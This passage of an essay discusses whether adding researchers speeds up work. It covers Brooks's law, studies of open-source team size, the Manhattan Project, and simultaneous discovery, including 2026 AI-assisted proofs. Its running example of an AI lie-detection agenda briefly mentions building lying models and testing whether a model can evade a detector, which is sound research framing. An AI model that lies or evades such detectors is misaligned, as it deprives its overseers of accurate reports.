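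Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues (1971), in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision*, studied the trade-off between time and cost for 29 new products, and used managers' estimates to calculate how fast each project should have gone to earn the most profit. Researchers usually measure the trade-off as an elasticity, the percentage by which cost rises when a project's duration falls by 1%. *The time-cost tradeoff in Research and Development* (1989), a literature review, reports elasticities between 1 and 2 in some studies, and that each further cut in time adds more cost than the last. Teece (2008) estimated elasticities for twenty projects that set up factories abroad with US technology. They were higher when nobody had used the technology commercially before, which suggests that rushing costs more when the work is new.

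An elasticity of 1 implies steeply diminishing returns to staff. At that elasticity, halving a project's time doubles its cost. If the cost is the number of people multiplied by the time they spend, this takes four times as many people. Doubling the staff cuts the time by only 29%, or by 21% if the elasticity is 2. These figures extend the estimates well beyond the small changes they describe, so they give only a rough idea of what a much larger group could do.

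Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, examined 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010 and estimated that about 88% could have been both faster and cheaper. Finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million on an average project. Scherer's early work with M. J. Peck had allowed for this, since overheads continue for as long as a project runs. Oil and gas projects involve much less discovery than research does, so the study is better evidence that many firms are slow for no good reason than that research can be sped up at no extra cost.

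Hurrying can also reduce what people learn. *The origins of time compression diseconomies* (Srikanth, Anand and Stan, 2021) found that British fertility clinics that built up experience faster had lower success rates. The difference was larger at clinics that mainly treated complex cases. This is some evidence that people need time between cases to learn from them, although clinics that grew quickly may have differed in other ways.

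### The Manhattan Project

Nelson's main historical example was the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. It employed 130,000 people at its peak and took just under three years, according to *Project Management in Extreme Situations*. A bomb needed either plutonium, which scientists had discovered only in 1941, or uranium-235, which makes up 0.72% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. In May 1942 officials were backing five ways to produce bomb material, each expected to cost about $100 million. James Conant, one of the scientists in charge, warned that dropping any of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

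He was right that nobody could pick the winner. Scherer recounts that the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Separating uranium in centrifuges was one of the favourites in December 1941, but it proved so difficult that the project cancelled the centrifuge plant within a year.

Parallel work nearly failed anyway. As Lenfle describes it, the project's leaders treated the methods as competitors until the summer of 1944, when neither of their two uranium processes was enriching the material enough. Meanwhile the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, had put most of its effort into a gun that would fire one piece of plutonium into another. Tests of the first plutonium from a reactor showed that it would set off the reaction too early, so the gun could never work with it. The project had a design for a uranium bomb but not enough enriched uranium to build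 one, and it had no workable design for a bomb that used plutonium.

Two decisions got the project out of this position. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, had kept a small group working on implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium. He reorganised the laboratory around implosion within two weeks. He also suggested using thermal diffusion, a separation method that the project had rejected at the start, to enrich uranium slightly before feeding it to the other plants. A contractor got 90 days to build 21 copies of an experimental Navy plant. By the spring of 1945, the project was using the three rival methods in sequence, passing uranium through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation.

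They could be combined because each took in uranium and put out more highly enriched uranium, so nobody had to redesign one plant to suit another. Lenfle also credits the project's management. Oppenheimer and General Leslie Groves, the project's director, could see the whole effort and had authority to move people between approaches. At Los Alamos, a weekly meeting kept scientists informed about each other's work. Five teams competing in isolation would have had no way to discover that two of their partly failed approaches could succeed together.

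The cost was enormous, and some of the work was wasted. The centrifuge plant never ran, and much of the work on the plutonium gun didn't help with plutonium, although the laboratory could use what it had learned about guns for the uranium bomb. The leaders also lost time by setting thermal diffusion aside and by seeing the separation methods as rivals for so long. Groves accepted waste for the sake of speed, on the principle that "time was more important than money". Lenfle thinks that with less urgency the leaders would have done more basic research first, and that the bomb would probably have come years later.

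The Manhattan Project shows that continuing work on a second approach can matter even when the first looks much better. In 1943 implosion was a backup with a small staff, and by July 1945 it was the only way to use the plutonium. But the project is a famous success that had almost unlimited funds, so it can't show how often trying several approaches at once works.

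## Why adding people to a project can slow it down: Brooks's law

If ten researchers on the lie-detection agenda each spend one day in five on coordination, they lose the work of two people. If that share grows with the group, each new member adds less than the one before, and eventually adding another reduces the group's total output. Fred Brooks, who managed the design of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, thought that software projects often reach this point. Brooks (1974) wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He introduced this sentence, now known as Brooks's law, with the words "oversimplifying outrageously".

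### Training and communication

Managers at the time estimated projects in man-months, as if ten people working for one month were the same as one person working for ten. Brooks accepted this equivalence for tasks like picking cotton, where workers don't need to communicate with each other. He compared tasks that can't be split at all to pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women are assigned to it. He thought much debugging couldn't be split either.

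People can divide most other programming work, but dividing it adds effort. Each newcomer has to learn the technology, the goals and the plan, so training effort rises in proportion to the number of newcomers. Communication effort can rise faster. If everyone has to coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for 5 people, 45 for 10 and 1,225 for 50.

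Brooks gave an example in which three people have four months for a task of 12 person-months. The first month's work takes them two months, which leaves nine person-months of work for the remaining two months. The manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, while the other two complete two person-months of work. The five trained people then have seven person-months left, plus the effort of dividing the task again and testing more pieces together. Brooks concluded that the product would be just as late as if nobody had joined.

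Training alone doesn't produce this result. Five people can do seven person-months of work in 1.4 months, so they would finish after 4.4 months, while the original three would have needed five. The extra work of dividing tasks and testing would have to take another three person-months to cancel this gain, and Brooks didn't estimate how long it takes.

We can work out in general when hiring pays off. Suppose m people join, contribute nothing for t months while s experienced members train them full time, and cause w person-months of reorganisation and extra testing. The project then finishes sooner only if the time it would have needed without them is longer than

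t(1 + s/m) + w/m

In Brooks's example, this is 1.5 months plus half of w. The formula leaves out the ongoing extra work of coordinating a larger team, so it somewhat overstates the benefit of hiring.

In *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, McConnell (1999) disputes both sides of this comparison. He thinks newcomers can't need a month of training on a project that is only two months old. He also argues that late projects usually have far more work left than their managers believe, and cites a survey in which business software projects overran their schedules by an average of 120%. A team that thinks it is three weeks from the end won't hire anyone, since the newcomers would still be learning when the project finished. If the end is really six months away, they would have had plenty of time to become useful.

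This mistake also makes Brooks's law look truer than it is. Suppose a manager adds two people and promises a release in three months, but it takes five. The team may blame the newcomers, even though the original estimate may have been wrong and the project might have taken six months without them.

McConnell accepts that adding people eventually becomes harmful, but thinks this happens later than Brooks suggested, and later still on projects with clear designs and good documentation. He cites advice from NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory to start with a few senior people and add more once they have mostly settled the requirements and the overall design. Brooks also quotes a Bell Laboratories manager's estimate that a large project can absorb about 30% more people a year. At that rate, its staff takes more than two and a half years to double.

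Computer scientist Bertrand Meyer wrote in Communications of the ACM (2019) that Brooks's law describes bad management. He cited published cost models and studies that agree extra staff can shorten a well-estimated schedule by at most about 25%. Meyer calls this limit a universal constant of software engineering. That is a strong claim to base on models of ordinary software projects, and the limit may not apply to research.

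### A team that shrinks as it grows

Suppose each additional member costs everyone on the team 2% of their time, or 48 minutes of a 40-hour week. A team of n people then does as much work as

n(1 − 0.02(n − 1))

people who never have to coordinate.

| People | Pairs | Share of time left for work | Output in full-time equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 92% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 45 | 82% | 8.2 |
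| 25 | 300 | 52% | 13 |
| 40 | 780 | 22% | 8.8 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 2% | 1 |

If each person spends 2% of their time keeping up with each colleague, output peaks at 25 or 26 people. Forty people get hardly more done than ten, because they spend more than three-quarters of their time keeping up with each other. If the time per colleague falls to 1%, the peak moves to about 50 people, who do as much as 25.5 people would if they spent no time keeping up with each other.

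Few teams of forty would work this way. They could split into four groups of ten, with one representative each. People would keep up only with their own group, except that the representatives would also keep up with each other. The team's output would then be 32.6 full-time equivalents instead of 8.8. The groups would need a stable interface, meaning a lasting agreement about what each will hand to the others. For example, the people who write test questions for the lie detector could agree on a file format with the people who train it, and the two groups would then seldom need to meet. If the format changed every week, they would need to talk constantly.

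The simple formula also has an absurd consequence, which is that 51 people produce nothing. Neil Gunther, who studies computer performance, proposed a law in which output falls more gradually. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008) gives it as

C(N) = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

where C is the output of N processors compared with one. The α term covers queueing, when processors wait for something that only one can use at a time. The β term covers the delay in keeping all their copies of the data consistent. When β is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law, and output rises towards a ceiling of 1/α. When β is above zero, output peaks at N = √((1 − α)/β) and then falls.

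In a research group, α might represent waiting for one senior person to approve each experiment, and β the time everyone spends learning what everyone else has changed. With α at 2% and β at 0.1%, output peaks at 31 people, who do the work of about 12. A hundred people would do the work of fewer than 8, but if waiting for approval were the only delay, they would do the work of almost 34. A second approver would shorten the wait but wouldn't reduce the time people spend keeping up with each other's changes, though splitting the group into modules might.

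*Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) applies Gunther's law to groups of robots as well as processors. The law is still an analogy when applied to people. A formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many different curves, so a good fit to a team's output would not show that queueing and consistency were the causes.

### Tests on software projects

Tarek Abdel-Hamid tested Brooks's ideas by simulation. In *The dynamics of software project staffing* (1989), he built a model of hiring and software development in which decisions feed back on each other, and used it to simulate the staffing of a real project. This let him change the staffing and see how far extra people could replace extra months. In *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimiliation*, he found that the rates at which staff leave, arrive and learn the job can raise a project's cost and duration by as much as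 40 to 60%. A simulation can compare the same project with and without the newcomers, which real managers never get to do. But its result depends on the training times and communication overhead the modeller chooses, and Brooks and McConnell disagree about those quantities.

Open-source projects provide more direct data, because they keep a public record of who changed which code and when. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, divided the histories of 164 projects into five-day windows and counted the active developers and commits (saved changes to the code) in each. Commits rose on average as the 4/3 power of the number of active developers, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many commits.

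They offered two explanations. One developer's change may prompt further changes, as when somebody fixes a bug that a colleague has just introduced. Alternatively, a few people make most of the commits, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. In that case total output could rise faster than team size even if nobody made anyone else more productive. They acknowledged that they had studied successful projects, where collaboration may have worked unusually well.

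Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer reported the opposite in 2016. According to Maillart and Sornette's *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016), the three researchers studied 58 popular projects with more than 50 developers each and measured output by the amount of text changed each week. They counted everyone who had contributed in the past 295 days as a team member. Output per member fell in proportion to team size raised to the power 0.86, so doubling a team cut each member's output by 45% and raised total output by only 10%.

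Part of the disagreement comes from who counts as a member. Many people contribute to a popular project only once or twice, and under the 295-day rule they make the team look large and unproductive even if the regular developers work as fast as ever. The five-day rule can err in the opposite direction. In the week before a release, more developers may contribute and each may also do more work, which would look as if the larger team had caused the higher output.

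Maillart and Sornette attributed the conflict partly to the choice of projects, because the effect they had found faded once more than 30 to 50 developers were active. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, checked this by applying each method to the other group's projects. Sornette's method showed rising returns in 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects, and Scholtes's method showed falling returns in 130 of the 159 Sornette projects they could trace. The choice of method therefore mattered more than the choice of projects.

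Gut and Goldman found a bias in each method. They could reproduce Sornette's results only by leaving out periods in which the link between team size and output wasn't statistically significant, which removed many periods when extra developers made little difference. Scholtes's data included the first months of each project, when a small team may upload code it wrote earlier, and this makes small teams look extremely productive. After they corrected for both problems, Sornette's method still found rising returns in about 85% of projects and Scholtes's in about 37%. The different definitions of a team seem likely to explain the remaining gap, but Gut and Goldman didn't test this.

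Gote, Mavrodiev, Scholtes and colleagues (2022) chose their sample more carefully in *Big Data = Big Insights?*. Most projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, are tiny, so they selected 201 projects spread across ten ranges of team size, from 2 members to 1,711. They tried eight measures of productivity. Among teams whose members edited the code of the same number of colleagues and made the same share of their edits to other people's code, a team twice as large had 22 to 30% lower output per member, so its total output was still 40 to 56% higher.

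However, developers in larger teams usually do work with more colleagues, and those who do tend to produce more. Without the adjustment, the coefficients that Gote and colleagues report imply a smaller fall, of 13 to 21%, which may be a better guide to what happens when a real team grows. Gote and colleagues suggest that this pattern could also explain some findings of rising returns, because in a sample of mostly small teams, the benefit of more collaborators could hide the drawbacks of a larger team.

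Developers were much less productive when more of their edits were to code that someone else had written, which fits Brooks's account of coordination and is a reason to give each group its own part of the code. Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!... I did it again*, repeated the analysis on ten projects with four programs for extracting data from code histories. Larger teams had lower output per member with all four, but the measures of who worked with whom differed so much between programs that one correlation changed sign. The lower output per person in larger open-source teams is therefore better established than its cause.

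There are exceptions even to that. Gut and Goldman describe a study of projects with fewer than 20 contributors in which returns rose until the team reached about ten people. Productivity was highest when a few developers did most of the work and others contributed occasionally. They also describe an analysis of company projects, which mostly found no reliable effect of scale in either direction.

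None of these studies tests Brooks's law, because none compares late projects that hired people with similar ones that didn't. They mostly show output per person falling while total output keeps rising. That is much weaker than Brooks's claim, but enough to explain why doubling a team doesn't halve the time.

### Whether large teams make different discoveries

Team size might also affect the kind of work people do. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans argued in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), later published in *Nature*, that small teams tend to introduce new ideas and large teams to develop existing ones. The published version covered 65 million papers, patents and software products. According to the summary in *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), small teams more often build on older and less popular ideas, and their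 discoveries often become the topics that large teams work on next.

They measured this with a disruption index. If a paper makes earlier work obsolete, later authors should cite it without citing the papers it was based on. Let F be the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B the number that cite both, and R the number that cite only its references. Then

D = (F − B)/(F + B + R)

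A paper with F = 70, B = 30 and R = 100 scores 0.2. A negative score means that later authors usually cite the paper together with the work it built on.

Huang and Xie (2026), in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, argue that the disruption index gives lower scores to papers with long reference lists. The more papers an article cites, the more likely it is that a later author who cites the article will also cite one of them, and larger teams cite more papers. In an analysis of 47 million papers, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from multi-author papers until their lists were as short as those of single-author papers, and disruption then rose with team size. They also proposed a measure that calculates the score against one reference at a time and averages the results. This average rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new measure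 ranks a Nobel-winning paper above an ordinary one about 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the original index.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, showing that a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper citing it can never produce a negative score on the new measure. Highly cited papers therefore score well almost automatically, which may partly explain why the measure is so good at finding Nobel winners. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 had negative scores on the original index, and 106 of those became positive on the new one. One of them reported creating an unusual state of matter in sodium atoms after another group had created it in rubidium, which sounds more like development than disruption.

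Lin and colleagues also compared papers with the same number of references, and found that team papers were more likely than single-author papers to be in the lowest 5% of the original index. This answers part of the criticism by showing that large teams more often produce work that builds heavily on earlier results, but it doesn't show that small teams more often overturn them. Huang and Xie say they can't tell from their data how adding an author affects a paper, since large teams may choose different topics or have more equipment. The dispute is too unsettled to justify breaking up a laboratory to get more original ideas.

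### Research agendas and software projects

The parts of an operating system have to run together, while many research findings are useful on their own. If one team publishes a result that lie detectors fail on medical questions, another team can use it a year later without the two meeting. A new team with its own approach therefore takes little of the existing teams' time, even when adding the same people to one of those teams would slow it down. Brooks's law applies more within a single large experiment, where everyone changes the same code or shares the same data.

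Research is also harder to divide because nobody can fully specify the parts in advance. If researchers discover halfway through that their detector misses lies of omission, the people who write questions, build the lying models and train the detector may all have to change their work and how it fits together. The advice to settle the design before adding staff is hard to follow when finding the right design is most of the problem. When the work depends on ideas that one person is still forming, colleagues may not be able to help at all. The alignment researcher Nate Soares has described researchers in this position as not "stacking".

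Newcomers to research may also take longer to become useful. If they need six months of training and each experienced researcher trains two of them full time, the formula for hiring gives a threshold of nine months, plus any time lost to reorganisation. Hiring them would probably help an agenda with three years of work left, but it would delay one with six months left. The threshold is much lower for people who already know the methods or can take on a separate task. It might be close to zero for copies of an AI system that already has the necessary knowledge, although they would still have to coordinate.

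## How often separate teams find the same thing

Separate teams spend little time coordinating, but they may make the same discovery. Historians call it simultaneous discovery when two or more teams independently reach the same result at about the same time. For example, Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both proposed evolution by natural selection. These examples show that duplication happens, but they don't show how often it happens.

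In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. Critics said the list was vague about when two ideas count as the same, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. For example, inventors in the United States, Britain and Russia all claim the light bulb, but they didn't all build the same one, as Clancy notes in *How common is independent discovery?*.

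In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), the sociologist Robert Merton pointed out that Friedrich Engels, Albert Einstein and many others had noticed before him that separate people often make the same discovery, so the idea was itself a multiple discovery. Merton thought that "singletons, rather than multiples, are the exception requiring distinctive explanation" (quoted in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*, 2014). A singleton is a discovery that only one person or team makes, while a multiple is made by several independently. As the historian John Hedley Brooke explains, scientists care about being first because they expect someone else to get there soon, so a singleton may be a discovery that others were also pursuing until the first announcement led them to stop. This is hard to check, because people who abandon a project rarely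 leave a record of it.

### Price's apple pickers

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price proposed a way to calculate how much duplication occurs. He imagined a thousand blindfolded people reaching at random for a thousand apples on a tree. Some would get an apple to themselves, and others would find somebody else's hand already on theirs.

Suppose N successful attempts fall at random on M results that people could find at the time. The chance that one attempt misses a particular result is 1 − 1/M, so the chance that all N miss it is

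(1 − 1/M)^N ≈ e^(−N/M)

The share of results that somebody finds is therefore 1 − e^(−N/M). If μ = N/M is the average number of attempts per result, the number of results that exactly k attempts hit is

M × e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

This is the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when many independent chances each have a small probability. With 1,000 attempts on 1,000 results, teams miss 368 results, find 368 once, and find 264 two or more times. The attempts produce 632 different results, and the other 368 attempts are repeats.

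| Attempts on 1,000 results | Different results | Results with two or more finders | Extra results from doubling the attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 90% |
| 500 | 393 | 90 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 632 | 264 | 37% |
| 2,000 | 865 | 594 | 14% |
| 4,000 | 982 | 908 | 2% |

Doubling the number of attempts always raises the number of different results by e^(−N/M), the fraction that nobody has found yet. If researchers have missed 90% of what they could find, twice as many attempts produce 90% more results, but if they have missed only 2%, almost all the extra attempts are wasted.

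Price compared the model with Merton's list of 264 multiple discoveries. Of these, 179 had two finders, 51 had three, and 17 had four. With an average of one attempt per result, the model predicts 184, 61 and 15, close to the actual counts. But 11 of the discoveries had six or more finders, and the model predicts fewer than one.

The ratios between Merton's counts also don't fit a Poisson distribution with a single average, as one would expect if some results attracted far more attempts than others. In a Poisson distribution with mean μ, the number of triplets divided by the number of doublets is μ/3, and the number of quadruplets divided by the number of triplets is μ/4. Merton's figures give a μ of about 0.85 from the first ratio and 1.3 from the second, and the six quintuplets imply about 1.8.

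Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found more large multiples than a Poisson distribution would produce in four datasets: Merton's list, 1,434 cases collected by the psychologist Dean Simonton, 880 from a database of protein structures, and 624 that they identified from citations. To find the last set, they looked for influential papers that had displaced the same earlier paper, as measured by the disruption index. For example, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church both reformulated Kurt Gödel's work on the limits of proof.

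The evidence Li and colleagues present doesn't establish their conclusion that breakthroughs are inevitable. Two papers can displace the same predecessor without making the same discovery, and a list of multiples leaves out every discovery that had only one finder. Li and colleagues also count James Watson and Francis Crick's model of DNA and Rosalind Franklin's work as a multiple, although Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data.

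In the 1980s, Simonton simulated six versions of the chance process. Some included the exhaustion of easy results, news of other people's successes and failures, or unequal chances of success. All six produced the same distribution of results found twice, three times and so on, but they differed in how many results nobody found. The gain from doubling the attempts depends on that number, so even a perfect fit to a list of multiple discoveries doesn't show how much more a field would discover with twice as many researchers.

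### Popular questions and shared news

Price's model assumes that every result is equally visible. Suppose instead that the 100 most prominent of the 1,000 results attract half of the attempts. A thousand attempts then find about 483 different results instead of 632, and two thousand find about 704 instead of 865. Assuming equal visibility therefore understates how common duplication is.

Real differences in visibility can be larger. Clancy describes data on protein structures in which the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Scientists could tell in advance which proteins would matter, and more teams worked on those. Papers about proteins that several teams had solved independently averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

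The model also assumes that nobody hears what anyone else has found. But people read about a finished result and move on, so duplication is rarer than the model predicts. A change at the US patent office suggests the size of this effect. In 2000 the office began publishing most applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patents, which could take years. Lück and colleagues, whose work Clancy summarises, estimated that earlier publication reduced later applications that overlapped with pending ones by 5 to 15%. Most of the overlap remained, perhaps because inventors didn't search the records or because 18 months was still too long.

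But communication can also increase duplication by drawing people to the same questions. The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side, and the share of citations to enemy papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers became less alike each year until the war ended, which is not what we would expect if isolation mainly caused people to repeat each other's work. Assuming no communication could therefore overestimate or underestimate duplication, depending on whether news of finished results, which prevents repetition, travels faster than news of promising questions, which can cause it.

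### How often it happens

Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules, keep unusually good records of duplication. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank before publication, and the bank usually keeps it secret for two to six months. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these records to find cases where a team deposited a structure before a rival's version became public, so neither team could have copied the other from the database. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%.

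In Price's model, a 5% chance that another team has the same target corresponds to an average of about 0.05 attempts per result. Doubling the number of teams would then produce about 95% more structures. This estimate is too optimistic for popular proteins, and the count includes only teams that finished within a few months of each other, so it misses anyone who gave up after hearing of a rival's success. Still, it suggests that duplication of finished work reduces this field's output far less than the famous examples suggest.

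Other estimates are mostly lower. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, which Clancy describes, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said this had already happened to their current project. If they were on average halfway through their current projects, it would eventually happen to about 2.5% of projects. In evolutionary medicine, 5.6% of the new technical terms that lasted first appeared in more than one paper in the same year, but some of those papers may have shared authors.

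Until 2013, US law gave a patent to the first inventor rather than the first applicant, so the patent office held proceedings to decide between rival claims. It issued 1,329 decisions between 1998 and 2014. Clancy calculates that even if every decision involved a true simultaneous invention, they would affect only about 0.02% of patents.

*Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) introduced an automated way to find simultaneous discoveries. The program looks for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same parentheses, which suggests that they credit both with the same finding. It found 10,927 pairs in the medical database PubMed, many of which had appeared back to back in the same journal issue. Dividing the number of pairs by PubMed's 29.3 million papers would understate the rate of simultaneous discovery, because the method works only for papers with enough citations and enough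 citing papers whose full text is available.

Duplication seems much more common among the most important results. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), which examined Nobel-winning work, classed 64 of 80 annotated papers as simultaneous discoveries. In 30 of these cases, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers. The other 34 papers acknowledged an independent discovery of the same thing, as the papers proposing the Higgs mechanism did.

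A research agenda probably has more duplication than a whole field, because the people working on it read the same papers and pursue the same goal. If everyone working on lie detection agrees that the next question is whether a model can evade the detector, several teams are likely to test it. Structural biology, the source of the 5% figure, has tens of thousands of possible targets, so the figure may be a poor guide to an agenda with twenty.

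### What second place costs

A team that finishes second loses less than scientists fear. Hill and Stein compared winners and losers of the protein races, whose outcomes were hard to predict from a team's experience or reputation. The losing paper was 2.6% less likely to be published and nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals. It received 21% fewer citations than the winning paper, or 44% of the two papers' combined total.

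The effect on careers was small but lasting. Five years later, losing scientists were about 6% less likely to be depositing structures, and their later work received 20% fewer citations (34% fewer for novices and 16% fewer for veterans). Reputation also affected credit. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65% of the citations, while a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

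Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists. The biologists put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27%, but the recorded rate was 3%. They expected to lose 59% of their citations if that happened, almost three times the actual loss. This fear gives them a reason to race, even though races are rare.

These losses to a scientist differ from the loss to science, because a paper can receive many citations without adding anything new. Teams that learned of a rival's success after their first experiments, but before depositing a structure, often rescued part of their work by adding more structures or studying what the protein does, and some used the winner's result to do so. Their contribution was then more than a plain duplicate, but they took 1.4 years longer to go from collecting data to depositing a structure than teams that lost after depositing.

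### Two proofs on the same day

In July 2026 Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at MIT, sent a friend a new proof in quantum cryptography. The friend was in a meeting with his adviser, Prabhanjan Ananth, hearing about another proof of the same result, which Ananth had found with Amit Sahai of the University of California, Los Angeles. Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that the researchers submitted the two papers three hours apart, and that both papers credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the main ideas.

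The problem concerned unclonable encryption, which uses the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Someone who intercepts a message should be unable to turn it into two versions that both reveal the text once the key is known. Earlier schemes were inefficient or secure only under certain assumptions, and both papers prove that an efficient scheme can be secure without those assumptions.

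Ragavan and Sahai were working on the question at the same time because both had heard it at the same research institute earlier that month. They used the model differently. Ragavan let it work for two hours at a time, then checked its progress and redirected it. Ananth and Sahai used a system built at Sahai's university to help AI models propose and criticise solutions. Ananth told Hall that when someone mentions an open problem now, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it".

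### Rival proofs about fluids

A larger apparent coincidence followed in September, though the people involved disagree about whether it was one. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the simpler Euler equations describe fluids without friction. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where some quantity such as speed becomes infinite. For the Navier–Stokes equations, this question was one of the Millennium Prize problems, each with a reward of $1 million.

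Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had worked on related problems for about a year with AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. By 22 August they had a computer-checked proof of a singularity in the Euler equations, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They announced it just before midnight on 7 September. Twelve hours later, OpenAI announced that a large group of its AI agents had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations with a smooth outside force. The agents had also solved the Euler problem. OpenAI accepts that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first on Euler, and claims priority for Navier–Stokes.

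OpenAI began its effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that others had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Buckmaster has asked whether the company followed a direction it had learned about from the pair's work, and whether private material from his use of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, contributed. OpenAI says it did not access their user data. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, the company considers it unlikely that "de-identified data derived from their usage" helped improve its models but can't rule it out. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two approaches appear different. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, report that OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts, and they decline to judge who did what.

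Even by OpenAI's account, the two efforts were only partly independent. The company says its agents found their own proof, but it chose the problem because of a rumour about the other team. When a team hears a rumour that someone has succeeded, it learns that the problem is within reach, which is valuable when nobody knows which problems are. Both teams also built on a method from two mathematicians in Spain, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already produced singularities with irregular outside forces. Both teams therefore faced the same well-defined next step, which was to produce singularities with smooth forces.

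### Whether similar models find the same things

If many researchers use the same AI model, their results might coincide more often, partly because the model may suggest the same questions to all of them. In the example where 100 of 1,000 results attract half the attempts, two teams are about 2.8 times as likely to choose the same target as they would be if every result were equally attractive. A model that suggests some questions much more often than others could concentrate attempts in a similar way, even among researchers who never speak to each other.

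Copies of a model may also try the same methods, and so succeed and fail on the same problems. And when a company releases a better model, all its customers become able to solve a new set of problems on the same day. Ragavan had tried and failed to solve the unclonable-encryption problem a couple of years before a new model made it easier. At least two teams then solved it almost at once.

The 2026 cases don't show how strong any of these effects is. In the July case, the shared talk explains why the teams chose the same question, and the new model may explain the timing. In the September case, the teams used different models, but one team had heard about the other. A better test would give the same list of open problems to several copies of one model and to several different models, then compare how much their solutions overlap. The test would also have to let the models choose their own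 problems, since a fixed list hides any tendency to pick the same ones.

Slow publication could add to the duplication. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of agents a broad topic and told them to make progress. Within weeks they had more results than they could review. They estimate a full review would take months and don't yet know how much of the work is new. Later in September, OpenAI said that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 other open problems, but it didn't immediately publish the solutions. Anyone who spent the following weeks on one of those problems may have been repeating finished work.

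### The uses of a second discovery

Merton criticised officials who wanted to fund only one team per problem because the rest seemed wasteful. The officials could see that several people had made the same discovery, but not how many others had tried and failed. With fewer attempts, perhaps nobody would have made it. Merton thought duplication mattered most for difficult, fundamental problems and was more likely to be wasteful on routine ones, which almost anyone can solve by working on them seriously.

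Merton wanted to know the best amount of redundancy but didn't calculate it. In the simplest case, each team has an independent chance p of solving a problem, and the k-th team adds p(1 − p)^(k−1) to the chance that anyone does. If p is 30%, the third team adds about 15 percentage points and the tenth adds about one, so the tenth team would do more good on a neglected problem.

If one team abandons a prominent problem, another will often solve it anyway. Clancy estimates that when someone abandons a typical project, there is a more than 50% chance that nobody else will publish the result within twenty years. If rivals have a 10% chance of finding it each year, as might be true of an important question, the chance that nobody publishes it falls to 12%. The results most likely to be missed are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them.

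A second discovery can also help an idea spread. Merton noted that scientists often overlook a published result until someone finds it again. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, but few biologists noticed them until other botanists reached the same conclusions in 1900.

A second team can also check the first team's result. This works best when the teams use different methods, because they are then less likely to make the same mistake. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its models had proved that more than 66% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of about 42%. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, an independent proof later reached the same figure by a different method.

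For lie detection, which has no computer-checkable proofs, using different methods matters more. Suppose two teams use copies of the same AI model to write test questions, and the model never writes any about lies by omission. Both teams could report that their detector works, but their agreement would be poor evidence. One team with a different source of questions might expose the problem sooner than ten more teams using the same model.

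## Why competition produces more duplication than is useful

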